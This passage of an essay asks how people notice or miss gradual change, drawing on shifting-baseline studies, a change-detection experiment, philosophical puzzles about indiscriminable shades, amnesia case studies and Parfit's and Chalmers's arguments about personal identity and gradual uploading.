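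A later study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), compared historical data on ten British bird species with what people believed about them. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), younger people were generally worse at recognizing the changes, but knowledge and experience of nature helped close the gap. This suggests that generational amnesia depends partly on how much attention people pay to birds, and that people can learn about a past they didn't see.

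### Missing real changes and seeing false ones

Someone with an accurate idea of the past still has to decide whether an odd observation is noise or a sign of change. Li, Massey and Wu studied this decision in *Learning to Detect Change* (2013), using coloured balls. A computer starts by drawing from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance, q, that it switches permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Participants know q and the contents of both bins, but they can't see which bin the computer is using. After seeing each ball, they estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

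Suppose the first two balls are blue. If blue is d times as likely from the blue bin as from the red one, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a switch as

[qd² + q(1 − q)d] / (1 − q)².

The two terms in the numerator stand for a switch before the first draw and a switch between the draws. When switches are rare (q = 0.05) and the bins are similar (d = 1.5), the probability of a switch is 17 per cent. When switches are common (q = 0.20) and the bins are very different (d = 9), it is about 96 per cent. (The paper prints 92 per cent, which is the answer for q = 0.10.) Someone who thought only about the two blue balls might say 60 per cent both times. In the first case they would think a switch likely when it probably hadn't happened, and in the second they would doubt one that was almost certain.

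Li and colleagues call this system neglect, because people respond to the signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them. Their 240 participants each played 20 rounds with one of 12 combinations of q and d. People overreacted most to blue balls when switches were rare and the balls gave little information. They underreacted most when the balls were very informative, especially if switches were also common. Of 48 comparisons between combinations, 41 went in the predicted direction. Practice helped in some combinations, but 39 of the 48 comparisons still fitted the pattern in the last four rounds.

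This experiment compares different people, because each participant saw only one combination. In an earlier experiment by Massey and Wu, the combination changed after every round, so each person saw many combinations, and the pattern was somewhat stronger. The same person could therefore make both mistakes. For example, after her usually cheerful husband has two gloomy evenings, a woman might decide that he has become unhappy, and in the same week ignore two low readings from a dependable gauge on an old boiler that often leaks.

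A switch between bins is abrupt, but most of the changes in this section are gradual. Li and colleagues report that another team also found system neglect when change was continuous. If that holds more widely, people will be slowest to accept a gradual change when their instruments are good and conditions are unstable, which is when they have the most reason to believe what they see.

### The puzzle of neighbouring shades

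Philosophers have asked whether it makes sense for a series of invisible steps to add up to a visible difference. A row of colour patches could run from red to orange in steps so small that neighbouring patches look the same, yet the first and last look different.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Is the same height as" is transitive. If "looks the same as" were transitive too, patch 1 would look the same as patch 3, and so the same as patch 4, and so on to the last patch. But patch 1 looks different from the last patch, so the relation can't be transitive. *Perceptual Indiscriminability* (De Clercq and Horsten, 2004) credits the philosopher Crispin Wright with a proof of this kind.

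We can also use the argument to find three patches that break the rule. If we compare patch 1 with each later patch in turn, the first one that looks different might be patch 12. Then patch 1 looks the same as patch 11, and patch 11 looks the same as patch 12, but patch 1 looks different from patch 12.

Speaks (2009) observes in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua* that such a trio is harder to believe in than a long row. Kistler explains the difficulty with three cloth samples, an example from the philosopher David Armstrong. If sample B has the same appearance as both A and C, then A and C seem to share that appearance and must look alike. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, accepts the trio anyway and concludes that some philosophical theories of experience are wrong.

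Delia Graff Fara, in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001), rejects the idea that a row of patches can have neighbours that all look the same and ends that look different. The blog post *Is looking the same as transitive?* (2007) sets out an argument that it attributes to her. Two things look the same to someone exactly when the way one looks is identical to the way the other looks. Identity is transitive, so looking the same must be too. If each patch looks the same as the next, the first must therefore look the same as the last.

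Fara argues that even a very small piece of a paint strip that fades smoothly from red to orange need not look uniform, so the strip need not be a counterexample. In a passage quoted in *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009), she says that a change looks continuous if, for any amount of colour change, however small, every sufficiently narrow piece of the strip looks to change by less than that amount. A piece can meet this condition and still look as if it changes slightly. In her doctoral thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997), she had concluded that either appearances never vary continuously or people have infinite powers of discrimination.

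Anyone who defends her view has to explain what happens at patch 11. They could say that that patch looks slightly different beside patch 1 than beside patch 12, or that patches 11 and 12 do look different but the viewer doesn't notice. De Clercq and Horsten defend Wright's argument against her.

Whether Wright or Fara is right, people can fail to notice a gradual change. With a threshold of 2 per cent, a person can't tell 100 grams from 101.5, or 101.5 from 103, but can tell 100 from 103. "Can't be told apart from" is therefore not transitive, even if "looks the same as" is. The dispute affects how the experience is described. On Wright's view, people may find no difference between neighbouring shades because the shades look the same, whereas on Fara's view the experience changed somewhere along the row and the viewer missed it.

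### Bringing the change back into view

Part way through a pilot study for Simons and colleagues' colour experiment, one woman realized that the changes weren't catching her attention. She began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them only when the film had ended, so that she could compare the first and last images.

The aunt does the same without trying. She hasn't seen the boy for a year, so she still pictures him as he was last summer and sees hundreds of imperceptible steps as one difference of six centimetres. Her memory may be wrong, though. A photograph doesn't change, and it can also show the earlier state to people who never saw it, such as the granddaughter who has known only a few sparrows. People need written measurements for quantities that a photograph can't show, such as the average temperature of a winter.

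Measurements reveal a gradual change only if someone compares recent ones with early ones. Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived* (2019) compared one American winter with two baselines. That winter was often colder than a baseline adjusted to 2011 to 2017, but warmer than the average for 1880 to 1929. The organization also says that people in 159 of 239 places perceived more cold weeks than there were, but it appears to have calculated this from Moore and colleagues' baseline rather than surveyed people.

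Visitors and old photographs show how much has changed, but widely spaced observations like these don't show how quickly. Frequent pencil marks of a child's height on a door frame show both.

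## Must people remember the earlier state to notice a transition?

If nobody had marked a boy's height on the door frame, his aunt would have to compare him with her memory of him from last summer. It seems that if she had forgotten him altogether, she couldn't notice that he had grown, and that if she remembered him as taller than he was, he would seem to have grown less.

### The comparison argument

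To judge that something has changed, a person must compare its present state with a reference state. Suppose a boy was 130 centimetres tall when his aunt saw him last summer and is 136 now. The growth she perceives is the difference between the height she remembers and the height she sees, so if she remembers him correctly, she perceives six centimetres. If she remembers him as 133, she perceives three, and if she has no idea how tall he was, she has no earlier height to compare with his present one. Losing the reference state should therefore prevent the judgement, and an error in it should produce an equally large error in the perceived change.

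People need to remember the earlier state to notice a change between one occasion and another, but they need very little memory to see something change as it happens. A person can watch the second hand of a clock move, but can only work out that the hour hand has moved from where it was earlier. Even watching the second hand takes some memory, since nothing moves in a single instant, but someone who remembered nothing of the past year could still see a door slam. Memory matters more for a slow transition, because there may be no moment at which a person could see it happening.

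People need a reference state to notice a transition, but it doesn't have to be a memory. A walker who finds a fresh stump knows that a tree stood there, although she never saw it. The aunt could look at a photograph of the boy or ask his mother. For private things, though, such as last year's opinions or last week's pain, memory is often the only source of a reference state.

### When memory works normally

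The boy's parents have good memories but still miss his growth, partly because they compare him with how he looked recently. They may also lack a clear older memory to compare him with. In *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, Schwarz (2007) explains that people remember a fairly unusual event as a separate episode, but frequent, similar events blend into general knowledge that isn't tied to a particular time or place. A patient who often sees a doctor can describe a typical visit but can't tell individual visits apart.

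Hundreds of family breakfasts presumably blend together in memory in the same way. The parents know what breakfast with their son is like, but they don't separately remember how he looked one morning in March. The aunt's few visits are easier to tell apart, so she may have a better reference state than the parents, as well as a larger difference to notice.

People can forget even distinct events. In a 1965 study that Schwarz cites, 42 per cent of sampled patients did not report an overnight hospital stay when interviewers asked about it a year later. Some may have preferred not to mention it, but others had probably forgotten. People do better when interviewers give them plenty of time and a calendar to mark with periods such as a first job, because each period they mark helps them recall and date other events.

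Memory is also a poor guide to how long something took. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients to rate their pain repeatedly during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Schwarz compares two of these patients, whose worst pain was about equal. One had an examination that lasted more than twice as long as the other's and involved more pain overall, but ended more gently. A few minutes afterwards, that patient rated the whole experience as less painful than the other patient did. Related studies also suggest that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore its length.

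If people remember longer transitions in this way, they may know that a change happened without knowing whether it took a month or a year. But a medical examination lasts only minutes, and these patients rated pain rather than speed, so this is only a plausible extension.

### When memory stops at a gap

Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, describes J.G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder. In 1975, J.G. had no memories of roughly the previous three decades and believed he was still a young man in the 1940s. When he saw his face in a mirror, he was stunned and confused. After a few moments of distraction, he forgot what he had seen and was at ease again.

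J.G.'s face had aged gradually, but he saw all the ageing at once. The comparison argument explains this well, because his reference state was the last face he remembered. He had no memory of any face between that one and the one in the mirror, so in effect he was observing himself at an interval of thirty years. The argument also explains why he was calm the rest of the time, when he had nothing to compare with his old idea of himself. Klein reports that patients with this kind of amnesia usually seem untroubled until something confronts them with the discrepancy. They seldom, if ever, believe they are much older than their surviving memories suggest.

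J.G. had been awake throughout the missing years. A person who had been unconscious for thirty years would have no experiences from that time to forget, but would make the same comparison on waking. In both cases the gap in memory makes a gradual change look like a jump, and the person can't tell from memory alone how gradual it was.

Sacks's best-known patients had survived the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, or "sleeping sickness", that followed the First World War, and some had then spent decades almost motionless. In 1969 he began giving them the drug L-dopa, and many could suddenly move and speak again. Not all of them had been unconscious during those years. One woman, whom Sacks calls Rose R., knew what year it was and could date major events that had happened during her illness, but she said it still felt to her like 1926.

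She therefore met the requirements of the comparison argument, since she remembered the 1920s, knew about the present, and could tell that they were different. Yet the intervening years did not seem real to her. Apparently a person can know that a great deal has changed without feeling that time has passed, and the argument explains only how they know it.

### When people revise their memories

Most memories are imperfect. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How pleasant was your childhood?*, note that people answer questions about their past by combining what they recall with inferences and their current beliefs. A reference state built this way may be wrong in a predictable direction. Two studies from the 1980s found errors in opposite directions.

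In an experiment that Michael Conway and Michael Ross published in 1984, students rated their study skills and then took a study skills course. The course didn't improve their skills on any objective measure, and the researchers hadn't expected it to. Afterwards, the students had to recall how skilled they had been at the start. According to Schwarz, they remembered being less skilled than they had originally reported, although they had an incentive to recall their earlier answers accurately. Students on the waiting list for the course showed no such bias, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

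Suppose a student gave herself 5 out of 10 both before and after a course, but now remembers the first mark as a 4. She perceives an improvement of one point, entirely because she misremembers the earlier mark. Ross proposes that people have implicit theories about which of their qualities change and which stay the same, and use these theories to work out what they used to be like. A student expects a course to make her better, so after finishing one she infers that she was worse before it.

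Researchers who evaluate courses call a student's changed view of her past a "response shift". *Controlling response shift bias* (2008) discusses cases in which a student's frame of reference for a rating changes between the start and end of a course. For example, a student might learn what good note-taking involves and realize that the 5 she first gave her own was too high. Her later, lower rating of her past would then be the more accurate one, whereas on Ross's theory it would be a mistake. Health researchers face the same choice between explanations when patients look back on how ill they were, and *Hi! How are you?* compares the two theories.

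A response shift alone doesn't easily explain what Conway and Ross found. The students had a reason to reproduce their earlier answers, and a new understanding of note-taking wouldn't change what those answers were. Also, a student who had only become a stricter judge would rate both her past and present skills lower, and so would see no improvement.

Gregory Markus found the opposite error in political attitudes. He used an American survey that began in 1965 with 1,669 pupils in their last year at 97 high schools, and one or both parents of each. Interviewers returned in 1973 and 1982, and in 1982 they also asked people what their views had been in 1973. Markus (1986) reported in *Stability and change in political attitudes* that, on most issues, what people remembered thinking in 1973 was more closely related to their 1982 views than to what they had actually said in 1973.

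A simple model shows how this hides change. Suppose a person's recollection is a mixture of the present view, with weight w, and the old view, with weight 1 − w. The person then perceives 1 − w times the real change. If w is 0.8, someone who has moved two points on a seven-point scale will remember moving only 0.4 points. If w is 1, the person will notice no change, however large.

Someone who remembers like this may be guessing sensibly. Suppose that people's views typically move by one point in nine years, while their memories of their old views are typically off by two points. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an old view gives the present view a weight of 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8. This estimate will be more accurate on average than memory alone, because most people haven't moved far, but it will hide most of the change from the few who have.

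How sensible the guess is depends on how stable people are. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) cite a large study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades and only a minority of their individual attitudes fluctuated. But in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979) compared people's recollections with their earlier interviews and found that over half of the participants in an American survey from 1972 to 1976 misreported their past partisanship.

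Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) surveyed voters twice and found that the voters underestimated how far their own positions had changed. But people can give different answers in two surveys without changing their minds. Lowenthal and Loewenstein also discuss the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that some people's answers to certain questions varied almost at random from one survey to the next. A man who gave an offhand answer in 1973 and a different one in 1982 may not have had an opinion, so he may be right when he says that it never changed. Some of the change recorded in a study like Markus's is therefore noise, which makes people look more forgetful than they are.

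Studies of remembered pain avoid some of this difficulty, because patients can record the pain as they feel it. Schwarz describes a study in which people with chronic pain kept daily pain diaries and later recalled the week's pain. Patients who were in severe pain at the time of recall overestimated it, and those who were in little pain underestimated it. A patient who was getting better would therefore tend to miss some of the improvement, even over a few days.

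The skills course and the political survey show that misremembering an earlier state can make people perceive a change that the measurements didn't show, or miss one that they did. It is still hard to predict which error a person will make. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, an article on how Romanians recall their political and economic past, points out that Ross recognized that people apply their theories only under certain conditions, but did not explore those conditions. People presumably expect to improve during a course because that is its purpose. Nine years of ordinary life have no such purpose, so people may assume that they have stayed much the same.

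### When most memories are gone

Klein's patient D.B., a man of 79, noticed that he had changed even though he could no longer recall anything he had ever done or experienced. A heart attack had starved his brain of oxygen. When Klein asked whether he felt like the same person as before the heart attack, D.B. answered "well not really" and explained that he couldn't remember things the way he used to. If losing the reference state prevented people from noticing change, he should have noticed very little.

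D.B. noticed a transition without being able to recall any moment from before it. He had no episodic memory (memory for particular experiences), but some of his semantic memory (memory for facts) had survived. He seems to have known as a fact that his memory had once been better, or to have inferred it from how other people remember. When questions exposed the gaps in his memory, he was troubled and asked, "I should, shouldn't I?" His reference state was a general standard of what a person ought to be able to do.

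The example has a weakness, because Klein's question mentioned the heart attack, which gave D.B. a before and an after. D.B. apparently gave little thought to the gaps in his memory unless somebody pointed them out. He might never have raised the subject himself, just as J.G. was untroubled until he looked in a mirror.

Henry Molaison (H.M.) could form almost no lasting new memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could still recall much of his early life, so his case is closer to J.G.'s than to D.B.'s. Klein quotes him as saying that he had failed more than the average person and was disappointed in himself. He was judging his whole life, most of which he couldn't recall. He may have based this judgement on his present situation, on childhood hopes that he still remembered, or on both.

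The British musician Clive Wearing is the hardest case for the comparison argument. After a viral infection damaged his brain in 1985, he could remember new experiences for only seconds. If the simple version of the argument were right, he would have felt no transitions except those he could see happening. Instead, he repeatedly felt that he had just woken up. He wrote in his diary that he was awake for the first time, then crossed out the entry when he felt that he had woken again.

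Wearing probably treated his lack of memories as evidence. People who have been awake can normally remember the last few minutes, and he couldn't, so he naturally concluded that he had been unconscious. He inferred a reference state, as the walker does with the tree, but his inference was wrong. Earlier written entries in his own handwriting didn't help, because he trusted his present feeling more than the page.

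B., another patient with an extremely short memory, seems to have felt the opposite. Klein writes that after a gas-poisoning accident in 1926, B. could reportedly remember nothing new for longer than about a second. Like J.G., he was perplexed by his own face in the mirror. But Gustav Störring, who studied him in the 1930s, thought his experience flowed smoothly from one moment to the next and he could carry a sensible task through to the end. If both descriptions are right, losing recent memories doesn't by itself determine whether a person feels a break.

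B.'s case calls for caution. Most spoken questions last longer than a second, so if he could understand and answer them, he must have kept something in mind for longer than that. Finishing a task is also weak evidence of continuous experience, since a person can see from a half-peeled potato what to do next, even without remembering that they started.

One person with no episodic memory who correctly judges that he has changed would be enough to show that people don't need episodic memory to make such a judgement. But his memory loss has to be complete, and the judgement has to be his own. D.B. probably meets the first condition and only partly meets the second.

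Single cases can't show how common a reaction is, and they are poor evidence of its cause. Brain damage rarely affects memory alone, so Wearing's sense of waking may have come from some other effect of his illness. Doctors are also more likely to write about patients who say something remarkable, and readers learn about the patients' feelings through the doctors' descriptions. To learn how often amnesia makes people feel a break, researchers would have to ask many patients with similar injuries the same questions.

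### Feeling like the same person

All these patients, even those who felt that something had gone badly wrong, spoke of it as something that had happened to them. Klein thinks psychologists and philosophers have misunderstood this because they confuse the feeling of being the same self with the evidence for it.

The evidence consists of things that a person could cite if someone asked, such as memories, facts about their life or the continuing existence of their body. The feeling is something that people normally have without citing anything. Nobody wakes up in the morning, reviews a few memories and concludes that they are probably the person who went to bed. Klein attributes the feeling to the self as subject, the "I" that has experiences, and the evidence to the self as object, the collection of traits and memories that this "I" can examine. In his view, the feeling isn't a comparison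 between past and present at all. If he is right, it could survive when every memory has gone. (Whether the person really is the same is a separate question, about which there are several philosophical theories.)

Klein's most striking example is Zasetsky, a Russian soldier whom the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria treated for a brain wound. Zasetsky lost much of his memory for both events and facts. He had trouble feeling where parts of his body were, and said he had no clear idea of his own preferences, beliefs or goals. But he was painfully aware of what he could no longer do. He worked for a long time to relearn reading and writing, and kept a record of his thoughts for Luria. Klein argues that Zasetsky must have felt that he continued through time, because he hoped for a better life.

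Zasetsky's hope suggests that he expected to be there in the future. It is weaker evidence that he felt identical with the man he had been before the war, since a person can hope for a better life with very little idea of the life they had. His distress at what he had lost is better evidence of that.

The patients may also have had more knowledge to rely on than their memory loss suggests. D.B. rated his own personality traits twice, and his answers agreed with each other and with how other people saw him. His ratings were as reliable as those of healthy people his age, although he couldn't accurately describe the traits of the daughter he lived with. K.C., who lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident, also still knew his own personality. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him about the next day, his mind was blank, but he understood that the past can't change and that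 the future can.

Klein acknowledges that this stable knowledge of one's own traits may help support the feeling of sameness, and even Zasetsky kept fragments of his past. The evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that the feeling can survive without episodic memory, but much less clearly that it can survive without any memory at all.

Klein also concedes that he can't rule out the simpler explanation that people never experience the "I" as changing because they never experience it at all. Someone who doesn't feel different may have a positive feeling of sameness, or may just have nothing to compare. It is hard to tell which by asking, because a patient would give the same answer in either case. Having nothing to compare seems enough to explain why J.G. missed thirty years of ageing, since he had forgotten those years.

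When asked about his heart attack, D.B. said that he wasn't really the same person, then added that of course he had lived a long life and hoped to keep at it. He thought that he had changed, and he took it for granted that he was the one who had changed. People with ordinary memories do the same when they say that they used to be shy. If Klein is right that this sense of being the same "I" involves no comparison, it will feel the same however much a person has changed, so people can't use it to tell whether they have changed.

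## Does changing by small steps keep someone the same person?

People with severe amnesia can still feel that they are the same "I". This feeling doesn't prove that a person has survived whatever happened to them, because surviving a transition is different from the transition feeling continuous to whoever is there afterwards.

The word "same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. When people say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident, they mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he is still alive.

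Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his brain and body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The man who wakes on Mars remembers pressing the button, and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think he is the traveller, while others think the traveller died on Earth and somebody exactly like him woke up on Mars. The man's feeling of continuity can't settle this, because he would have it in either case.

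The machine replaces a person all at once. Many people find it easier to believe that the person would survive if the same change happened gradually.

### Chains of memory

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke held that a person's identity reaches back as far as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Seemuth Whaley's *Psychological Approaches to Personal Identity* gives a common reading, in which a person today is identical to a past person if and only if they remember experiences the past person had. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to forget anything one had done, and Parfit objects that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning.

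In 1785, Thomas Reid showed that the theory also leads to a contradiction. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. Years later, as a young officer, he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines whether someone is the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

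Locke's defenders can repair his theory with chains of memories. Parfit defines psychological connectedness as direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Connectedness comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections, and it can join two times that share few direct links or none. The general has forgotten the flogging, but on each day of his life he remembered much of the day before, so a chain of memories connects him to the boy who was flogged.

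A theory of this kind also has to distinguish real memories from false ones. Seemuth Whaley points out that this risks circularity, because a memory seems to be real only if the person who has it is the person who had the experience. Parfit avoids the circle by using "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's.

He also suggests that a link in the chain is strong enough if it has at least half the direct connections that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. Suppose the usual number is 1,000. A woman starts with 1,000 connections to herself as she is today, and each year she keeps 90 per cent of those that are left. After t years, 1,000 × 0.9ᵗ remain. That is 531 after six years and 478 after seven, so she falls below half during the seventh year. After twenty years, 122 are left. But she keeps forming new memories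 and plans, so each day is still strongly connected to the next, and on this account she is the same person throughout.

Real forgetting is less regular, since people forget most lunches within days but remember their first language for life. But any memory loss that is slow enough has the same result.

The halfway mark applies to each day separately, so the speed of a change matters. Someone who lost 49 per cent of their connections every day would have less than 1 per cent left after a week (0.51⁷ is about 0.009), yet every link in the chain would still be strong enough. If the whole week's loss happened in one night, the chain would break. By this standard, small steps keep someone the same person, even when one large step to the same state would not.

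### The Combined Spectrum

The woman in this example keeps the same living brain. Parfit also describes the Combined Spectrum, a range of imaginary operations that change body and mind together. In the first case, scientists change nothing about a man. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at age thirty, and he wakes with a few of her memories and a liking for acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and he keeps fewer of his own memories. In the last case, they destroy his brain and body and build a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

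The man clearly survives at the near end of the range and clearly doesn't at the far end. There might be a sharp line between them, so that replacing a few more cells and changing one more trait would kill him. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because neighbouring operations hardly differ and no experiment could find the line. Somewhere in the range, a patient would be the first to believe he was not the original man, but his belief would not be evidence of where the line was.

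He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will I survive?" has no answer. Once someone knows how many of their cells and memories will remain, there is nothing more to know. Similarly, people don't think there must be a hidden fact about whether nine grains of sand make a heap, and they could simply decide that a heap needs ten.

This is much harder to accept about oneself. Suppose the man learns that whoever wakes from the operation will be in agony. He wants to know whether he will feel it, and "partly" doesn't seem to be a possible answer, because somebody will feel all of it. Parfit admits that his conclusion seems incredible here, but he finds it even harder to believe that there is an undetectable line between life and death. Drawing an arbitrary line wouldn't help the man, since it couldn't make one operation as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death.

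In the Combined Spectrum, the man undergoes only one of the possible operations. The puzzle is different if a surgeon instead performs tiny operations on him every day until he is exactly like Garbo. Each day he would keep nearly all of his connections to the day before. If continuity can have any cause, he would survive the whole series, although a single operation with the same result would have killed him. Parfit also describes a stricter version of the theory, on which radical and unwanted changes made by tampering with the brain break the continuity of character. Without some such restriction, a person can survive an unbroken series of changes that removes everything he or anyone else would recognize about him.

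### Bodies and further facts

Some philosophers avoid this result by tying identity to the living body. Parfit retells Bernard Williams's argument for this view. In it, a surgeon tells a man that he will soon suffer terrible pain. During the pain, the surgeon will flip one switch to remove the man's memories, another to give him Napoleon's memories, and a third to give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the man a reason to stop dreading the pain. If he will feel all of it, he can survive without any psychological connections to his earlier life.

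But bodies have borderline cases too. A man's body presumably survives if surgeons replace 1 per cent of its cells with exact duplicates, but not if they destroy it and build a copy. It is hard to say whether it survives if they replace 30 or 60 per cent. Someone who ties identity to the organism must either believe that survival ends at some exact percentage, even if we can't tell which, or accept that a question about their own survival may have no answer.

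Coseru (2024) argues in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* that it helps to think of an organism as a process rather than a thing. An organism keeps itself going by constantly changing, so its identity isn't threatened when its parts change, but it is threatened if the organism stops generating, organizing and regulating itself. He finds it hard to imagine a machine that could take over this activity, since machines depend on factories and power grids.

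Other philosophers think survival is a further fact, beyond any continuity of body or mind. Roderick Chisholm held that the question "Will I be that person?" always has a definite answer, even when every ordinary test of identity fails. Parfit replies that this makes sense only if people are separately existing things, such as souls. Evidence could have supported the view that people are such things. For example, scientists might have found that replacing a patient's cells one by one left his mind unchanged, until one more replacement turned him into someone completely different. What scientists know about the brain suggests instead that a mind can change by any amount.

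*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) suggests that the further-fact view could still be true. Chalmers points out that Parfit himself appears to accept further facts about consciousness. He adds that someone who believes in further facts about survival need not hold that survival is all or nothing. If so, the Combined Spectrum counts against a soul that is either wholly present or wholly absent, but not against every kind of further fact. Philosophers have reached no consensus. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view.

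### Replacing a brain part by part

The most detailed argument that small steps preserve a person concerns uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. If Daveₙ is the system after n months, the argument is as follows:

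1. Each system is identical to the one before it, so that Dave₁ is Dave, Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on.
2. If each system is identical to the one before it, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Chalmers also has to show that Dave stays conscious. If he doesn't, his consciousness must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many. It seems very unlikely that replacing one neuron, or part of one, could switch it off. If it faded, Dave might see only in black and white yet sincerely insist that he saw colours as well as ever, because every circuit would send the same signals as the tissue it replaced. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about his own experience. This gives some reason to think that Dave stays conscious, but questioning him could not confirm it, because he would give the same answers either way.

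The argument about identity resembles the reasoning that a single grain of sand is a heap, because both assume that if each small change is harmless, the total must be too. Chalmers raises this objection himself, and whether it works depends on what "harmless" means.

If each replacement preserves nearly all of Dave, the losses add up. At 99 per cent a step, only about 37 per cent remains after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). Red can turn into orange in the same way, through neighbouring shades that nobody can tell apart. But Chalmers claims that each system is strictly identical to the last. Strict identity carries over any number of steps, so his conclusion follows from his premises. The premise that every step preserves identity exactly is doubtful, though, and the smallness of the steps can't establish it.

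Suppose the surgeons removed 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month and put nothing in its place. These steps would be just as small, and Dave might cope well with the first, but he would be dead long before the hundredth. So if gradual uploading is safe, that is because each circuit does the work of the tissue it replaces. Someone who thinks identity depends on the living organism denies that this is enough, and can say that Dave loses 1 per cent of himself every month.

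Chalmers answers that brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so if gradual replacement kills people, everyone may already be slowly dying of it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must keep the same atoms to survive, but a weaker one to someone who thinks they must remain living organisms, because a body replaces living tissue with more living tissue.

Chalmers has another argument, based on Dave's experience. If Dave stays awake during the operation, his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, so he has a single stream of consciousness throughout. Chalmers thinks this is a very strong reason to say that one person survives the whole operation. Inferring the whole from the parts is fairly safe here, because a stream that continues at every moment has no gap. It is less clear that one stream must always belong to one person. The man who slowly turns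 into Garbo could also have a single stream if he stayed awake. Chalmers would probably accept that this man survives, because he thinks people could survive a gradual overhaul of their whole mental architecture.

### Speeding it up

If Dave can survive an upload that takes years, it is hard to see why he would die in one that takes hours, minutes, or seconds. At the limit, surgeons would replace his whole brain in an instant. Chalmers uses this sequence to argue that people might survive instant uploading too.

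This is also an argument from small steps, except that each step shortens the duration instead of shrinking the brain. Halving 100 months 28 times gives about one second, but no number of halvings gives zero. The intermediate stages also stop serving their purpose as they get shorter. A half-replaced brain that lasts a month can think and make plans, while one that lasts a thousandth of a second has hardly any time to do anything. Chalmers concedes that the case for continuous consciousness weakens as the surgeons replace larger pieces at once, and that the instant version may differ from all the others.

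His opponents can say that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one at a time still have the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from scratch, they arguably have a new one. Parfit describes two operations that challenge this idea. In one, a surgeon replaces a diseased brain in a hundred stages, each time removing a hundredth of it and inserting a healthy replica of that part. In the other, he removes all the parts before inserting any replicas. The original brain survives only in the staged operation, because there each new part joins the existing brain.

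He compares the brain to a club with fifty members, all of whom want to resign. Under the rules, a new member can join only in the presence of forty-nine existing ones. The club continues with fifty new members if the old ones leave one at a time and a newcomer replaces each of them, but it ceases to exist if they all leave together.

The two patients, however, wake up with exactly similar brains made of the same new parts. Parfit can't believe that the order in which a surgeon removes and inserts the parts could make the difference between life and death. He concludes that either he is not his brain or identity is not what matters in survival. He thinks connectedness and continuity matter, and both patients have them. Chalmers is more cautious. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before an instant upload that destroyed his brain.

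### Surviving with different values

A person can survive a transition and still lose what they cared about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they value. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman deciding whether to become a mother can't rely entirely on her present preferences, because they may change once she has the child.

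Parfit gives a more fanciful example, in which two people fuse into one. One lives for socialism and Wagner's music, and the other is a Conservative who hates Wagner. Their opposing passions cancel out, and the resulting person is a tone-deaf floating voter. Parfit thinks the socialist could reasonably regard this as nearly as bad as death. But the same man might be glad if hypnosis rid him of his laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, even though that would also cut connections to his past. How bad a change is depends on which features a person loses as well as how many.

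People can also lose their values gradually. A man might stop loving his wife and give up his ambitions one by one without any break in psychological continuity. Parfit suggests that such a man could speak of an "earlier self". To show that this is natural, he quotes a novel in which a wife has waited fourteen years for her husband, but the man who returns will be a stranger with his name. The wife would see fourteen years of change at once, like the aunt who visits once a year, while the husband has lived through it day by day.

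Parfit acknowledges that talking about earlier selves suits only changes with a sharp boundary. If a man's connections to his past weaken gradually, calling him a new self suggests a break that never happened, and it is better to say how much of those connections remains.

In a 1998 discussion of the technological singularity, Alexander Chislenko recommended giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process instead. He thought people would otherwise feel threatened even by improvements, because changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it. His view might comfort someone upset at how much they have changed, but it doesn't tell them when one process ends and another begins. Chislenko expected future systems to depend less and less on what they were made of. Coseru also thinks in terms of processes, but biological ones, which a computer might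 not be able to continue.

### What the feeling of continuity proves

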